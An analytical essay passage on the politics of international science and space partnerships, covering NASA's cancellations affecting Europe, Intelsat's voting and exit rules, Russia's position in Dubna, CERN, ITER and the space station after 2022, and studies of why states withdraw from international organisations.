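Gateway was supposed to keep the station partnership together, without Russia, after the International Space Station closed. Europe was responsible for the I-Hab living module, the Lunar View refuelling and cargo module, and the Lunar Link communications system. Payload's *With Artemis Changes, Europe is Left Holding the Bag* puts the cost to Europe at hundreds of millions of euros.

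In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cancelling Gateway in its 2026 budget. Congress refused, and that summer provided $2.6 billion specifically to complete the station. As late as January 2026, ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said NASA remained committed to it, according to Payload's *ESA Outlines a Busy Year Ahead*.

On 24 March NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that he was "pausing" Gateway to concentrate on a base on the Moon's surface. *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026) reports that Aschbacher had said the previous Thursday that NASA had not yet briefed him on its plans. ESA had published a new Gateway blueprint only the week before. Airbus, which was making the power distribution system for an American module, formally learned of the pause during Isaacman's presentation. Next Wave Wire's *NASA’s Shift on Moon Base Timeline Adds Pressure for Europe’s Space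 Plans* (2026) reports that the administration then asked for no new discretionary money for Gateway in 2027.

In January 2026 Congress ended Mars Sample Return, a joint U.S.-European plan to bring back rocks that an American rover has been collecting on Mars, even though it rejected most of the cuts the president had proposed for NASA. The mission's estimated cost had reached $11 billion, and NASA had found ways to reduce it to about $7 billion. Universe Today's *NASA's Mars Sample Return Is Dead, Paving The Way For China* reports that the rover had already filled 33 sample tubes. Europe was building the spacecraft that would carry them to Earth.

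NASA shelved Gateway even though Congress had funded it, and Congress stopped funding Mars Sample Return even though NASA had worked to make it cheaper. A foreign partner therefore depends on both the administration and Congress, since either can end a mission.

Europe has tried to find other uses for its hardware. In June ESA decided to continue designing I-Hab up to the last major review before manufacturing, slow down work on Lunar View, and consider Lunar Link for its Moonlight satellites, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Details Next Steps for Agency’s Gateway Contributions*. It has also proposed sending the Mars return spacecraft to study the planet and relay communications. Daniel Neuenschwander, ESA's director of exploration, said Europe could not afford to bring the samples back on its own.

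ESA must also renegotiate an agreement for three astronaut flights to Gateway. Aschbacher told AFP that he would ask for seats to the Moon's surface instead, and that the talks would have to settle what Europe must contribute in return (The Standard's *Europe to negotiate with NASA on lunar missions*). Canada did better from a similar deal, in which it offered a robotic arm for Gateway in exchange for flights. A Canadian flew around the Moon in April 2026, days after the pause, so Canada had received part of what it was promised, while Europe had spent years building hardware and had yet to receive any of its seats.

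### Cuts at home as well as abroad

NASA's defenders can argue that its reasons for cancelling missions have little to do with foreign partners. The solar spacecraft it dropped in 1981 was American. The administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut NASA's science funding by 47 per cent, with most of the losses falling on American researchers. Congress had already abandoned the Super Collider, a project on American soil. American firms also lost work when Gateway stopped. Isaacman cited hardware and schedule problems, and the two companies building lunar landers had told NASA they did not want to use Gateway's orbit.

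This is a fair account of NASA's motives, but its partners still have a reason to object. Suppose NASA needs another 300 to finish a joint mission that is worth 250 to the United States and 150 to Europe. Cancelling would leave the United States 50 better off, even though the mission is worth 400 to the two partners together and costs only 300 to finish. If Europe offered to pay 60 of the remaining cost, the United States would gain 10 by finishing and Europe would gain 90.

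Nobody can offer a compromise if Europe learns of a cancellation only after NASA has decided on it. When Britain threatened to leave CERN in the 1980s, the other members had years to look for a compromise. A firm duty to consult before cancelling would help Europe more than a promise of money that Congress cannot be forced to keep. Consultation would not have saved every mission, since Europe could not have covered a gap of several billion dollars for Mars Sample Return.

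### Did Europe stop trusting NASA?

European officials talk about needing more autonomy in space. *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy* (Jones, 2026) presents the question for Europe as "Do we pilot, or are we merely passengers?" But the same officials are asking governments for larger budgets, and American unreliability is one of their best arguments, so their decisions are better evidence than their statements.

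Europe joined the space station in 1988 despite the loss of confidence in 1981. After NASA's withdrawals in 2011 and 2012, Europe still readmitted it to the gravitational-wave and X-ray observatories, and in 2020 it joined Gateway under another agency memorandum. Europe may have seen no point in holding out for a government agreement, because one that let Congress refuse the money would have been little better than a memorandum.

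Europe became more careful about what it left to NASA. When ESA examined the NASA cuts proposed for 2026, it found 19 missions at risk and concluded that it could probably absorb the effect on 16 of them. The other three were EnVision, a mission to Venus, and two successors to the missions NASA had left in 2011, LISA and the X-ray observatory NewAthena. All three would have needed more money, but Carole Mundell, ESA's director of science, said that European industry had the necessary technology, so this time Europe could have replaced the American parts.

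Europe, however, has never had its own way of getting astronauts into orbit. Schmitt attributed the gap in ESA's exploration funding in November 2025 to doubts about activities that depended on the United States. Those doubts reduced European spending before Gateway stopped, but did not immediately produce a European alternative.

In early December 2026 ESA said it would ask ministers meeting in Rome on 15 December to redirect €260 million. American decisions, including NASA's offer to launch the Mars rover, had freed most of this money. According to UA.News' *ЄКА планує попросити близько 110 млн доларів на пілотовану програму*, €100 million would go to early work on a European crew vehicle, €100 million to a robotic lunar lander and €60 million to more Orion service modules.

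The crew vehicle would cost about €9 billion by 2036, and the first €100 million is about 1 per cent of that. Governments would not decide whether to build it until 2028. Even if they build it, the vehicle will reach only low Earth orbit, so Europe will still need NASA to put astronauts on the Moon, as Infobae's *La ESA deberá seguir colaborando con la NASA para pisar la Luna* (2026) reports.

The extra service modules may give Europe more immediate protection, because Orion cannot fly without them and NASA has no replacement ready. But that protection lasts only as long as NASA wants to fly Orion. The administration's 2025 proposal would have retired the capsule after the third Artemis mission, according to The Space Review.

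## Intelsat: how members renegotiated American control

In the early 1960s, no European government could launch a satellite, so they all depended on American spaceflight even more than they do now. In 1964 they joined Intelsat, an American-led consortium that would own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Intelsat's first rules let the United States block any decision. In 1973 the members replaced those rules, and the United States gave up its veto but remained a member.

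### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States could probably have built the network alone. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to set up a global system with other countries. COMSAT (1978), the firm's account of its first fifteen years, dates the company's formation to 1 February 1963. Comsat raised $200 million by selling shares, the same amount the partners estimated the first satellites and their control stations would cost.

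*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) explains why Washington shared the early Intelsat system with other countries. The Kennedy administration was losing the space race and wanted a quick success in a field where the United States led. It also wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own network, but its satellites would have needed expensive ground stations, and most of its traffic was between the United States and Europe.

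Washington also needed help from other governments. A satellite call between two countries needed a ground station in each, and an international body, where each country had one vote, decided which radio frequencies satellites could use.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Their joint rocket, Europa, was still in early testing. They therefore negotiated as a bloc with the United States, and obtained access to the technology and a say in how Intelsat used it.

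### Who could block what

Each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the investment it agreed to pay. Negotiators estimated the quotas from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61 per cent of the votes. Hadshar gives 60.1 per cent, which looks like a slip. New members could take up to 17 per cent, reducing the founders' shares in proportion. At that limit, the United States would keep 50.6 per cent if it started with 61, but just under half if it started with 60.1.

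| Members | Votes in 1964 | Votes if new members took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | – | 17.0 |

The governing committee could settle routine matters by a simple majority, so the United States could win those votes alone if enough other members attended. On fourteen important subjects, including budgets, launches and the choice of satellites, the votes in favour had to exceed the American vote by at least 12.5. In 1964 the United States had 61 votes, so a proposal on one of these subjects needed 73.5. The other members had 39 votes between them and could pass nothing without the United States, which needed 12.5 of their votes to pass a proposal on these subjects.

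The United States still needed 4 votes from Europe even if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported it. Britain had 8.4 votes and France and Germany had 6.1 each, so any one of the three could supply enough. Blocking a proposal took more than 26.5 votes. The seven largest European members together had 27.0, so Europe could use its veto only if it stayed nearly united.

On its own, Europe could only delay decisions about the first satellites. If the committee had not agreed on the type of satellite, or on a particular budget item, contract or launch, within 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5 votes beyond its own to approve it. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so with their support it could overrule all of Europe. If Japan alone sided with Europe, the proposal would fall 2 votes short. According to Hadshar, the United States had insisted on bringing these three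 countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. The threshold was almost certainly chosen to match their combined vote.

New members would reduce the American share but could also weaken Europe's veto. If they took the full 17 per cent and all supported the United States, their votes alone would give it the 12.5 it needed. A proposal could then pass even if Europe, Canada, Australia and Japan all voted against it.

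Comsat cast the American vote and managed the system. It chose the contractors, but the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. When bids were equally good, Comsat was supposed to spread contracts roughly in proportion to members' quotas. This rule was much weaker than the European Space Agency's geographical return, because a firm had to match the best bid before its nationality counted.

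Unlike the Concorde treaty, the agreement also protected members against rising costs. Each member committed to its share of $200 million, which was $16.8 million for Britain. If the system needed more, a member could refuse to pay and let others take over part of its quota. The members had to hold a special conference before raising the total above $300 million.

### The promise of new terms

Europe also signed because the United States promised to renegotiate. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so European governments could hope to bargain from a stronger position. American negotiators accepted renegotiation because they cared most about the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use.

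But the agreement guaranteed only a conference. It would remain in force until a replacement took effect, so Washington could prolong the talks to keep the favourable rules. Hadshar reports that the American negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

The collection *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* includes an American contribution on the permanent arrangements from October 1967. Governments met in Washington in February and March 1969, but had so many competing proposals that they appointed a preparatory committee to narrow them down. At a second conference a year later, Japan and Australia offered a compromise. They had been two of the three countries whose votes could help the United States overrule Europe. A working group turned their proposal into a draft, and a third conference agreed on the text in May 1971. The new agreement came into force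 in February 1973, more than three years after the target date.

The United States could have blocked the new agreement, which needed the approval of members holding two thirds of the quotas. Europe still had no good alternative to Intelsat, since its Europa rocket had not put a satellite into orbit. But the United States had already obtained most of what it wanted from early control. Intelsat had chosen geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground stations, and had reached every continent in 1969. Refusing new terms would have broken the promise that had helped bring Europe in, only to keep powers the United States no longer needed as much.

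### How the American veto ended

The agreement, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), created a board of governors and capped each governor's share of the votes at 40 per cent. If a member's use of the satellites entitled it to more, the other governors divided the excess equally, which helped small members most.

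The cap alone would have left the United States with a veto, since a major decision normally needed two thirds of the votes and the other governors would have had only 60 per cent. But a proposal could also pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes, so seventeen governors on a board of twenty could overrule the United States. The United States now needed at least three allies to block a proposal. It also needed another 26.7 per cent of the votes, from at least three governors, to pass one by the normal rule, compared with 12.5 per cent previously.

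Comsat lost its management role more slowly. It continued the technical work under a six-year contract, which paid its costs plus a fixed fee, while Intelsat built up its own staff under a director general. The director general still had to contract out as much technical work as practicable, so Comsat could compete for it. The members also dropped the link between contracts and quotas. Intelsat had to choose the best bid from any country, which probably suited American manufacturers.

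### Paying by use, and getting money back

A companion treaty, the Operating Agreement (published by the Government of Malta), tied each member's investment share to its use of the satellites. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March from the previous six months' charges, with a minimum of 0.05 per cent. Members whose shares rose paid those whose shares fell, at a price based on the depreciated value of Intelsat's assets minus its debts. For example, if Intelsat was worth $400 million, a member whose share rose from 5 to 7 per cent paid $8 million.

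This avoided the mismatch between cost and benefit that formulas based on national income can produce. Intelsat's members also earned a return. Charges for using the satellites were supposed to cover running costs, repay members' capital and pay them roughly the market rate of interest on it.

A member could leave at any time on three months' notice. Intelsat then owed the member its share of the net value. A member with a 5 per cent share of $400 million, for example, was owed $20 million. Intelsat would normally pay this over the period in which the other members recovered their capital. The departing member still had to contribute to projects authorised before it gave notice, unless the board excused it, but Intelsat would eventually repay that money too. A member that leaves ITER, by contrast, still owes its contribution to construction. Intelsat could offer better terms because its satellites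 earned money.

Members could leave with little penalty, but the notes to the treaty published in 1981 record only one withdrawal, by the Republic of China (Taiwan) in December 1976. The People's Republic of China joined the following August, so the withdrawal probably had more to do with which government represented China than with the terms of membership.

### Taking traffic elsewhere

A member that wanted to use other satellites did not have to leave. No article of the 1964 agreement forbade regional systems, though Hadshar writes that the 1964 arrangements disallowed them. The agreement's preamble only stated the aim of a single global system. The 1971 agreement kept that aim and set out a procedure for building separate systems.

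A member planning domestic satellites had to consult the board about whether they would interfere with Intelsat's frequencies or orbits. If the satellites would carry international traffic, the member also had to consult the assembly of member governments, where each government had one vote, about whether they would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". The assembly had six months to reply and could only make a recommendation. Members did not have to consult anyone about satellites used solely for national security.

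A member that followed the procedure was entitled to ignore the advice, but doing so could hurt the others much as a partial withdrawal would. Suppose a member accounts for 10 of Intelsat's 100 units of traffic and moves 5 of them to a regional satellite. Its share falls from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent, and if Intelsat is worth $400 million, the other members must pay it about $19 million for the difference. The satellites cost about as much to run as before, so Intelsat must also raise its charges by about 5 per cent to bring in the same revenue. Because the member has defected without withdrawing, it can still use Intelsat's satellites and, with fewer votes, take part in decisions about a competitor to its own system.

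Domestic satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat followed in the 1980s. The United States had wanted a single global system but then encouraged competition. In 1984 President Reagan decided that separate international satellite systems were in the national interest, and in 1988 an American company, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite.

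The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable also opened in 1988. During the 1990s Intelsat lost its telephone traffic between fixed points to cables and turned to other services, especially in regions without cables. Some of the telephone companies that held shares in Intelsat had helped pay for the cables.

### Why the members privatised Intelsat

In 2001 the members transferred Intelsat's satellites to a private company. Hadshar attributes this largely to a loss of support among developed countries, for two reasons. Competition had undermined Intelsat's prices, and the end of the Cold War had made its political purpose less important to the United States.

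The pricing problem came from the treaty, which required Intelsat to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. Suppose a circuit costs 60 on a busy route between rich countries and 120 on a quiet route to a poor one, and two thirds of the circuits are on busy routes. A uniform charge of 80 covers the total cost. If a rival then offers 70 on the busy routes, Intelsat can keep its charge and lose that traffic, or charge everyone 70 and lose money. In the earlier example's terms, the uniform charge is no longer in the core, because the countries on busy routes can do better without the others.

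The end of the Cold War is a weaker explanation. The United States began supporting rival satellites in 1984, several years before the Cold War ended, and Intelsat survived for a decade after it. Still, once the American government no longer needed to win over developing countries, it had less reason to protect a system that kept their prices low. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in the United States if it did not privatise.

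The treaty also made Intelsat slow to respond to competitors. Its assembly normally met every two years and had to authorise some new services. Amendments needed ratification by at least two thirds of member governments and could not take effect until eight months after the assembly had approved them. A private company could change its prices and services much faster, although it had less reason to serve unprofitable routes.

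The governments kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO, which oversees the orbital positions and frequencies they once held jointly through Intelsat. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) says its members have lost several of these positions in recent years. In the latest case, the government responsible for registering the position asked to cancel it four days before an amendment meant to protect such positions took effect.

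## Political rupture: the Dubna institute after 1989 and Russia's partners after 2022

The end of the Cold War removed much of the political purpose of both Intelsat and the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow. The Soviet Union and ten other socialist states had founded the institute in 1956 as their counterpart to CERN. Most of its Eastern European members nevertheless stayed for another three decades, and several left only after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The invasion also forced CERN, ITER and the space station partners to decide whether to keep working with Russia, and they made different choices.

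### Dubna before the invasion

At the start, the Soviet Union paid 50 per cent of the Dubna institute's budget and China 20 per cent, so the other nine founders paid about 3 per cent each on average. At CERN, the two largest founders each paid less than a quarter. Every Dubna member has one representative on the governing committee, whatever it pays, but the Soviet Union and then Russia dominated the institute in other ways. Hryn'ova (2026), in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, reports that only one non-Russian physicist has directed it, Dezső Kiss of Hungary, from 1989 to 1991. Hryn'ova is a Ukrainian-born physicist at the French research agency CNRS and a strong critic of the institute.

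East Germany's membership ended with German reunification, and Hungary later gave up its membership. Germany and Hungary still take part under bilateral agreements, according to JINR, as do Italy, Serbia and South Africa. These associates have no seat on the governing committee. Poland, Bulgaria and Romania remained full members, as did Czechoslovakia's two successor states.

By 2022 the institute had 19 members, according to vyzkumne-infrastruktury.cz's *Czech Republic withdraws from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (2022). Nine of them were former Soviet republics, so the break-up of the Soviet Union had added members. Russia paid more than 80 per cent of the budget, and the others paid an average of about 1 per cent each. This low cost probably helps explain why governments that had abandoned communism saw no need to leave. The institute had also built good relations with the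 West. It made equipment for CERN's experiments, and CERN gave it observer status in September 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea.

### Who left Dubna after 2022

The Czech government began to withdraw from the Dubna institute in April 2022, and the president signed the decision on 16 August. The withdrawal took effect on 1 January 2023, according to Odessa Journal's *The Czech Republic has stopped joint nuclear research with Russia*. Ukraine's cabinet approved its withdrawal on 2 September 2022. Ukrinform's *Ukraine withdraws from JINR headquartered in Russia* (2022) reports that Ukrainian scientists had condemned the institute's representatives for being passive about the invasion. Poland had also left by the beginning of 2023.

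Slovakia suspended its membership instead of withdrawing, which let it stop taking part without having to reapply after the war. In May 2022 it told the institute that it was freezing its research activities, and Hryn'ova dates the suspension to 2023. Krzysztof Rusek, a Polish physicist who had served on the institute's scientific council, told Research Professional News that a country that withdrew would find it "very hard to join again".

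Some accounts list Bulgaria as suspended at the start of 2023, but Hryn'ova counts it as an active member in early 2026, along with Romania, which had considered leaving in 2022. Moldova was still on the institute's list of members in April 2024 but has since left. Its departure reduced the total to 15, including Slovakia and North Korea, although the institute suspended North Korea in 2015 because of United Nations sanctions.

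Russia could easily replace the departing members' contributions. The budget was close to $200 million in 2023, of which the members other than Russia together paid less than $40 million. Even if the departing members had supplied half of that $40 million, Russia could have covered the loss by raising its own contribution by about an eighth. Dubna continued to build its new collider, NICA, which was 95 per cent ready in March 2026, according to 360.ru's *Международная сессия определила этапы запуска NICA в Дубне*.

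The institute found it harder to replace lost contacts than lost contributions. Before 2022, more than 1,000 scientists from partner organisations visited Dubna each year, according to Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research deeply embedded in Russia's military efforts*. In its research plan for 2026, the institute warns that governments may limit cooperation with institutes in six European countries, including Germany and Romania. Russian citizens now make up 93 per cent of the staff.

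The countries that left also gave up research. Radio Prague International's *Czech-Russian nuclear research terminated after over 60 years* reports that all 25 Czech experts at Dubna had been asked to leave and that many joint projects would probably remain unfinished.

### CERN lets its agreement with Russia expire

Russia was an observer at CERN and had never been a member. Its institutes worked there under a five-year cooperation agreement that renewed automatically unless either side gave at least six months' notice. CERN could therefore end the relationship without expelling a member or breaking a treaty.

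CERN reduced its cooperation with Russia in stages. On 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. Later that month, according to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), it endorsed a halt to exchanges of money, materials and staff. Scientists who already worked at CERN could mostly continue. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that people from Russian institutes who held CERN passes in the spring and summer of 2022 could use them until 30 November 2024.

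The CERN Council voted in December 2023 to let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. Cooperation with Belarus, which had helped Russia in the invasion of Ukraine, ended on 27 June 2024, and cooperation with Russia ended on 30 November. Russian citizens employed by institutes in other countries could stay.

About 1,000 scientists from Russia had worked with CERN before the war, including several hundred from Dubna. By 2024 fewer than 500 were still affiliated with Russian national institutes, a CERN spokesman said in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. They made up less than 3 per cent of CERN's roughly 17,000 researchers worldwide. According to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024), about 90 scientists found positions in Europe or the United States that let them remain. Roughly 100 doctoral students had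 to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades. With the equipment spread over ten years, the total is about 7.3 million francs a year, less than half of what Austria was paying CERN when it nearly left in 2009. Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, thought the experiment teams had passed on the Russians' knowledge in most cases, though he acknowledged that some research might suffer. The teams had more than two years to arrange the handover before the agreement expired.

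### Why CERN kept its link with Dubna

CERN has a separate agreement with the Dubna institute, which is legally an international organisation. In March 2022 the CERN Council suspended the institute's observer status and applied much the same restrictions as it had to Russia. The agreement was due to renew in January 2025, so CERN had to give notice by July 2024 to prevent this.

In March 2024 the CERN Council voted on whether to end CERN's agreement with the Dubna institute (JINR). T-invariant (2024), a news site for Russian-speaking scientists, reported that the opponents of renewal fell short of two thirds. In June the Council decided not to terminate the agreement, as Gianotti (2024), then CERN's director general, confirmed in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session*. The agreement now runs until January 2030. According to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, Dubna's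 scientists could still take part in June 2026 under the 2022 restrictions.

Automatic renewal probably helped Dubna. If T-invariant is right about the threshold, a little more than a third of the votes was enough to keep the agreement in force. If CERN had needed the same majority to renew the agreement as to end it, supporters of cooperation would have needed two thirds.

Some physicists value the agreement. Hannes Jung, who works on one of CERN's large experiments, told Physics Today that it was "positive to maintain this channel" to Russia. But keeping the agreement weakened CERN's break with Russia. T-invariant reported in 2024 that scientists from other Russian and Belarusian institutes were using Dubna to get new CERN passes. Hryn'ova found 244 Dubna researchers and family members with access to CERN's sites in late 2025.

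She argues that this access helps Russia's arms industry, because Raduga, which designs cruise missiles, is also in Dubna. Public documents show that the institute and Raduga have worked together. In 2014, for example, the institute reported testing the same detector electronics at a CERN beam and on Raduga's test stands, with a military representative supervising the work at Raduga. At least 80 of the institute's 212 Russian partners are under sanctions. This is good evidence of close ties, but it doesn't establish that anything learned at CERN has improved a missile, which would be hard to find out because the programmes are secret. Ukraine's government imposed sanctions on the institute in August 2025.

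### ITER could not expel Russia

The ITER agreement has no provision for members to expel another member. Science|Business reported that Jan Panek, a European Commission official, told the European Parliament this in March 2022.

An expulsion clause like the European Space Agency's would probably not have allowed ITER to expel Russia, because it covers only members that fail to meet their obligations, and Russia was meeting its own. Even under a broader clause requiring a two-thirds majority, five of the seven ITER members would have had to agree, so Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea would have needed China or India, neither of which had condemned the invasion.

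The other members also could not easily leave together and start again, because Euratom, as the host, may not withdraw and the half-built reactor is in France.

Russia was also making parts that the reactor needed. It was to supply much of the superconducting material for the magnets and eight gyrotrons, a third of the planned total, to heat the plasma. Its largest single component was a 200-tonne ring-shaped magnet that took more than eight years to make. Leonid Khimchenko, a scientist at Russia's ITER centre, said that "the tokamak will not work" without it. Research Professional News described ITER as technically exempt from the sanctions. However, European ports had closed to Russian ships, and the magnet, which was due to leave St Petersburg in May 2022, did not leave until November (Euronews, 2022). The six-month delay did little damage because construction was already late for other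 reasons.

As a full member of ITER, Russia also kept its vote. In 2023 Britain, which had lost its place in ITER by leaving Euratom, considered becoming an associate member. *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (Science|Business, 2023) noted that Russia would have to approve any new formal relationship. Russia can also veto an extension of the ITER agreement beyond 2042.

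European politicians have continued to object to Russia's membership of ITER. In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, a question to the European Commission, the Swedish MEP Teodorescu Måwe (2025) called that membership deeply problematic but accepted that excluding Russia would endanger the whole project. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a member can leave only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. Harici puts Russia's share at 9.1 per cent of a project costing about €19 billion, which would be roughly €1.7 billion.

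The European Union controls what it buys for its own contribution to ITER. Panek suggested in 2022 that the EU could stop using Russian companies, and the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* called for strict enforcement of sanctions, including limits on buying components for the European share. Such measures can reduce Russian firms' income from ITER without affecting Russia's membership.

ITER's managers have meanwhile moved closer to Russia. In June 2026 the director general, Pietro Barabaschi, went to St Petersburg and signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, where Soviet scientists built the first tokamak. The agreement covers joint research and the training of young scientists, according to ITER (2026). Russia's science minister visited the ITER site in France the following month. In September, Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) described a dilemma for the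 EU, which had made fusion a strategic priority while relying on Russian expertise and technology.

### The space station and the Mars rover

The space station agreement has no expulsion procedure either. Its partners had less time to look for alternatives because people were living on board and the station relied heavily on Russian propulsion. After the invasion, Russian officials threatened to withdraw, but in 2026 Russia was still a partner and the station still had a permanent crew.

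ESA acted differently on the ExoMars rover, giving up Russia's rocket and landing platform even though a European platform would cost its members another €360 million. It could keep the unlaunched rover on the ground while engineers built new parts, but a crewed station could not wait for replacements.

### What best explains the differences

The table compares the five relationships.

| Project | Russia's position | How the others could end it | What they depended on | Position in 2026 |
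|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russian institutes | Observer with a cooperation agreement | Notice before renewal | Scientists, some equipment and money | Ended in November 2024 |
| CERN and Dubna | Separate agreement with an international organisation | Notice before renewal | Scientists and equipment | Continues with restrictions |
| ExoMars | Partner in one mission | ESA could stop the joint work | Landing platform and rocket | Ended after the invasion |
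| ITER | Full member | No expulsion procedure | Magnet, heating devices and other parts | Continues |
| Space station | Full partner | No expulsion procedure | Propulsion and other systems in orbit | Continues |

Russia's legal position fits these outcomes best. Russia stayed in the two projects where it was a full member or partner and no procedure existed for expelling it, and lost its place in the two where it had only an agreement that the other side could end. Dubna is the exception, because CERN could have ended its agreement with the institute but too few CERN members wanted to.

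Dependence on Russian parts explains less. If it had been decisive, ESA would have kept Russia in ExoMars, where the missing hardware cost seven times as much as the hardware CERN lost, which was worth 50 million Swiss francs (the franc and the euro were roughly equal in value). But dependence does affect how much money and time a break takes. ESA could at least buy a substitute. ITER might eventually have replaced the Russian magnet too, after years of further delay.

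ITER's experience since 2022 helps a little in judging whether Russia's partners kept it in because they needed its parts or because the agreement did not allow them to remove it. Russia has delivered the magnet, so its partners now depend on it less. If they had been keeping Russia in only for its parts, pressure to remove it should have become more effective. Instead, the Commission repeated in 2025 its 2022 answer that the agreement did not allow removal. However, Russia still has other components to supply and install, so its partners still depend on it to some extent.

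A Russian withdrawal would have raised safety concerns only on the International Space Station. Nobody would have been in danger if Russia had left ITER, which had yet to produce any plasma, or if Russian scientists had stopped working at CERN.

The legal and practical explanations also share a cause. Governments made Russia a full partner in ITER and the station because it had technology and hardware to offer, and large suppliers can usually obtain stronger rights. A partner that agrees to spend years making a 200-tonne magnet has good reason to refuse a clause that would let the others expel it and keep the magnet.

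Russia had its own reasons to stay in ITER. If it left, it would still owe its construction contribution, and its scientists would lose their place in a project for which Russia pays less than a tenth of the cost. European governments that wanted Russia out could not count on it to leave voluntarily.

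## Do members leave because of the bargain or because of politics at home?

Several governments left the Dubna institute because of the war in Ukraine, but most members that have left a consortium, or tried to, wanted to save money. The project may have become a bad bargain for them, or their domestic politics may have changed. Either explanation is easy to construct afterwards, so a fair test has to start from what each would predict beforehand.

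### Two sets of predictions

If members leave because of the bargain, they do so after a change in the project's cost, their share of the bill or the work, or their alternatives to membership. A new government that inherits the same terms stays, and better terms bring a former member back. If members leave because of politics at home, they do so after an election or a budget crisis, even though the terms haven't changed. A coalition partner or a parliament can reverse the decision without any concession from the other members.

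For this test, the terms of the bargain cannot include how much a government values the project. If they did, a new minister's weaker interest in physics would count as a change in the bargain, and the bargain could explain every exit.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes two United States cases, the first mostly about the bargain and the second mostly about politics at home. In 2018 the Trump administration threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs and dropped the threat before the notice period ended. The United States left UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, in 2018 under Trump, returned in 2023 under Biden and plans to leave again at the end of 2026, with Trump back in office. The bargain also played some part in the UNESCO case, because the Biden administration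 saw improvements in the agency's management and finances.

### What the statistics show

The largest body of evidence comes from two political scientists who searched news archives and found 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022. That is three or four a year, with no upward trend.

They report that, by some calculations, governments did not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave. Vabulas put the figure at 80 per cent in an interview by Khan (2025), *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*. Nobody keeps an official register of threats, so any count depends on what journalists reported and what researchers treat as a threat. About half of the countries that left later returned, although an article by the same authors two years earlier put this at 40 per cent.

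*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that leaving is usually a way of bargaining. A dissatisfied government first argues, votes and makes deals inside the organisation. If that fails, it threatens to leave, or does leave, to make the other members choose between changing the organisation and losing a member.

Two of their findings support this account. Countries whose policies differ most from those of the other members are more likely to leave, probably because they lose more arguments with them. Countries with declining power are also more likely to leave, since they have reason to bargain before their position weakens, whereas a rising country can wait. Nationalist governments were no more likely to leave than others, but that result depends partly on how nationalism was measured. The measure was based on political parties, and a leader can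 be more nationalist than his or her party.

These findings apply only loosely to consortia. The data cover organisations with a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. CERN and the European Space Agency qualify, but Concorde involved only two governments and the members of Airbus were firms. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas study three withdrawals in detail, from the International Labour Organization, the International Whaling Commission and the European Union. The data also exclude the partial exits that matter most in consortia, such as Germany's cut in its Eurofighter order.

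The paper's main measure of how far a country's policies differ from other members' is its votes in the United Nations. Those votes may reveal a good deal about a dispute over human rights, but they would not have shown that France needed a fighter for its aircraft carrier and Germany did not.

Members used exit as a bargaining tool in only some of the consortium cases. Spain asked CERN for lower dues before it left, and Britain used threats of leaving ELDO and CERN to reduce its share of the costs. But Austria didn't ask CERN for anything in 2009, and neither did Britain when it refused to join the 300 GeV accelerator. Those governments wanted to spend the money on something else.

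### The case for domestic politics

In the draft paper *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, Weyrauch (2021) points out that policy differences predict far more exits than occur. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2019 statistical models covered 150,000 to 420,000 observations, each of one state in one organisation in one year, but only about 200 withdrawals. Most governments with a reason to leave therefore stayed. Weyrauch thinks domestic opposition often kept them from leaving.

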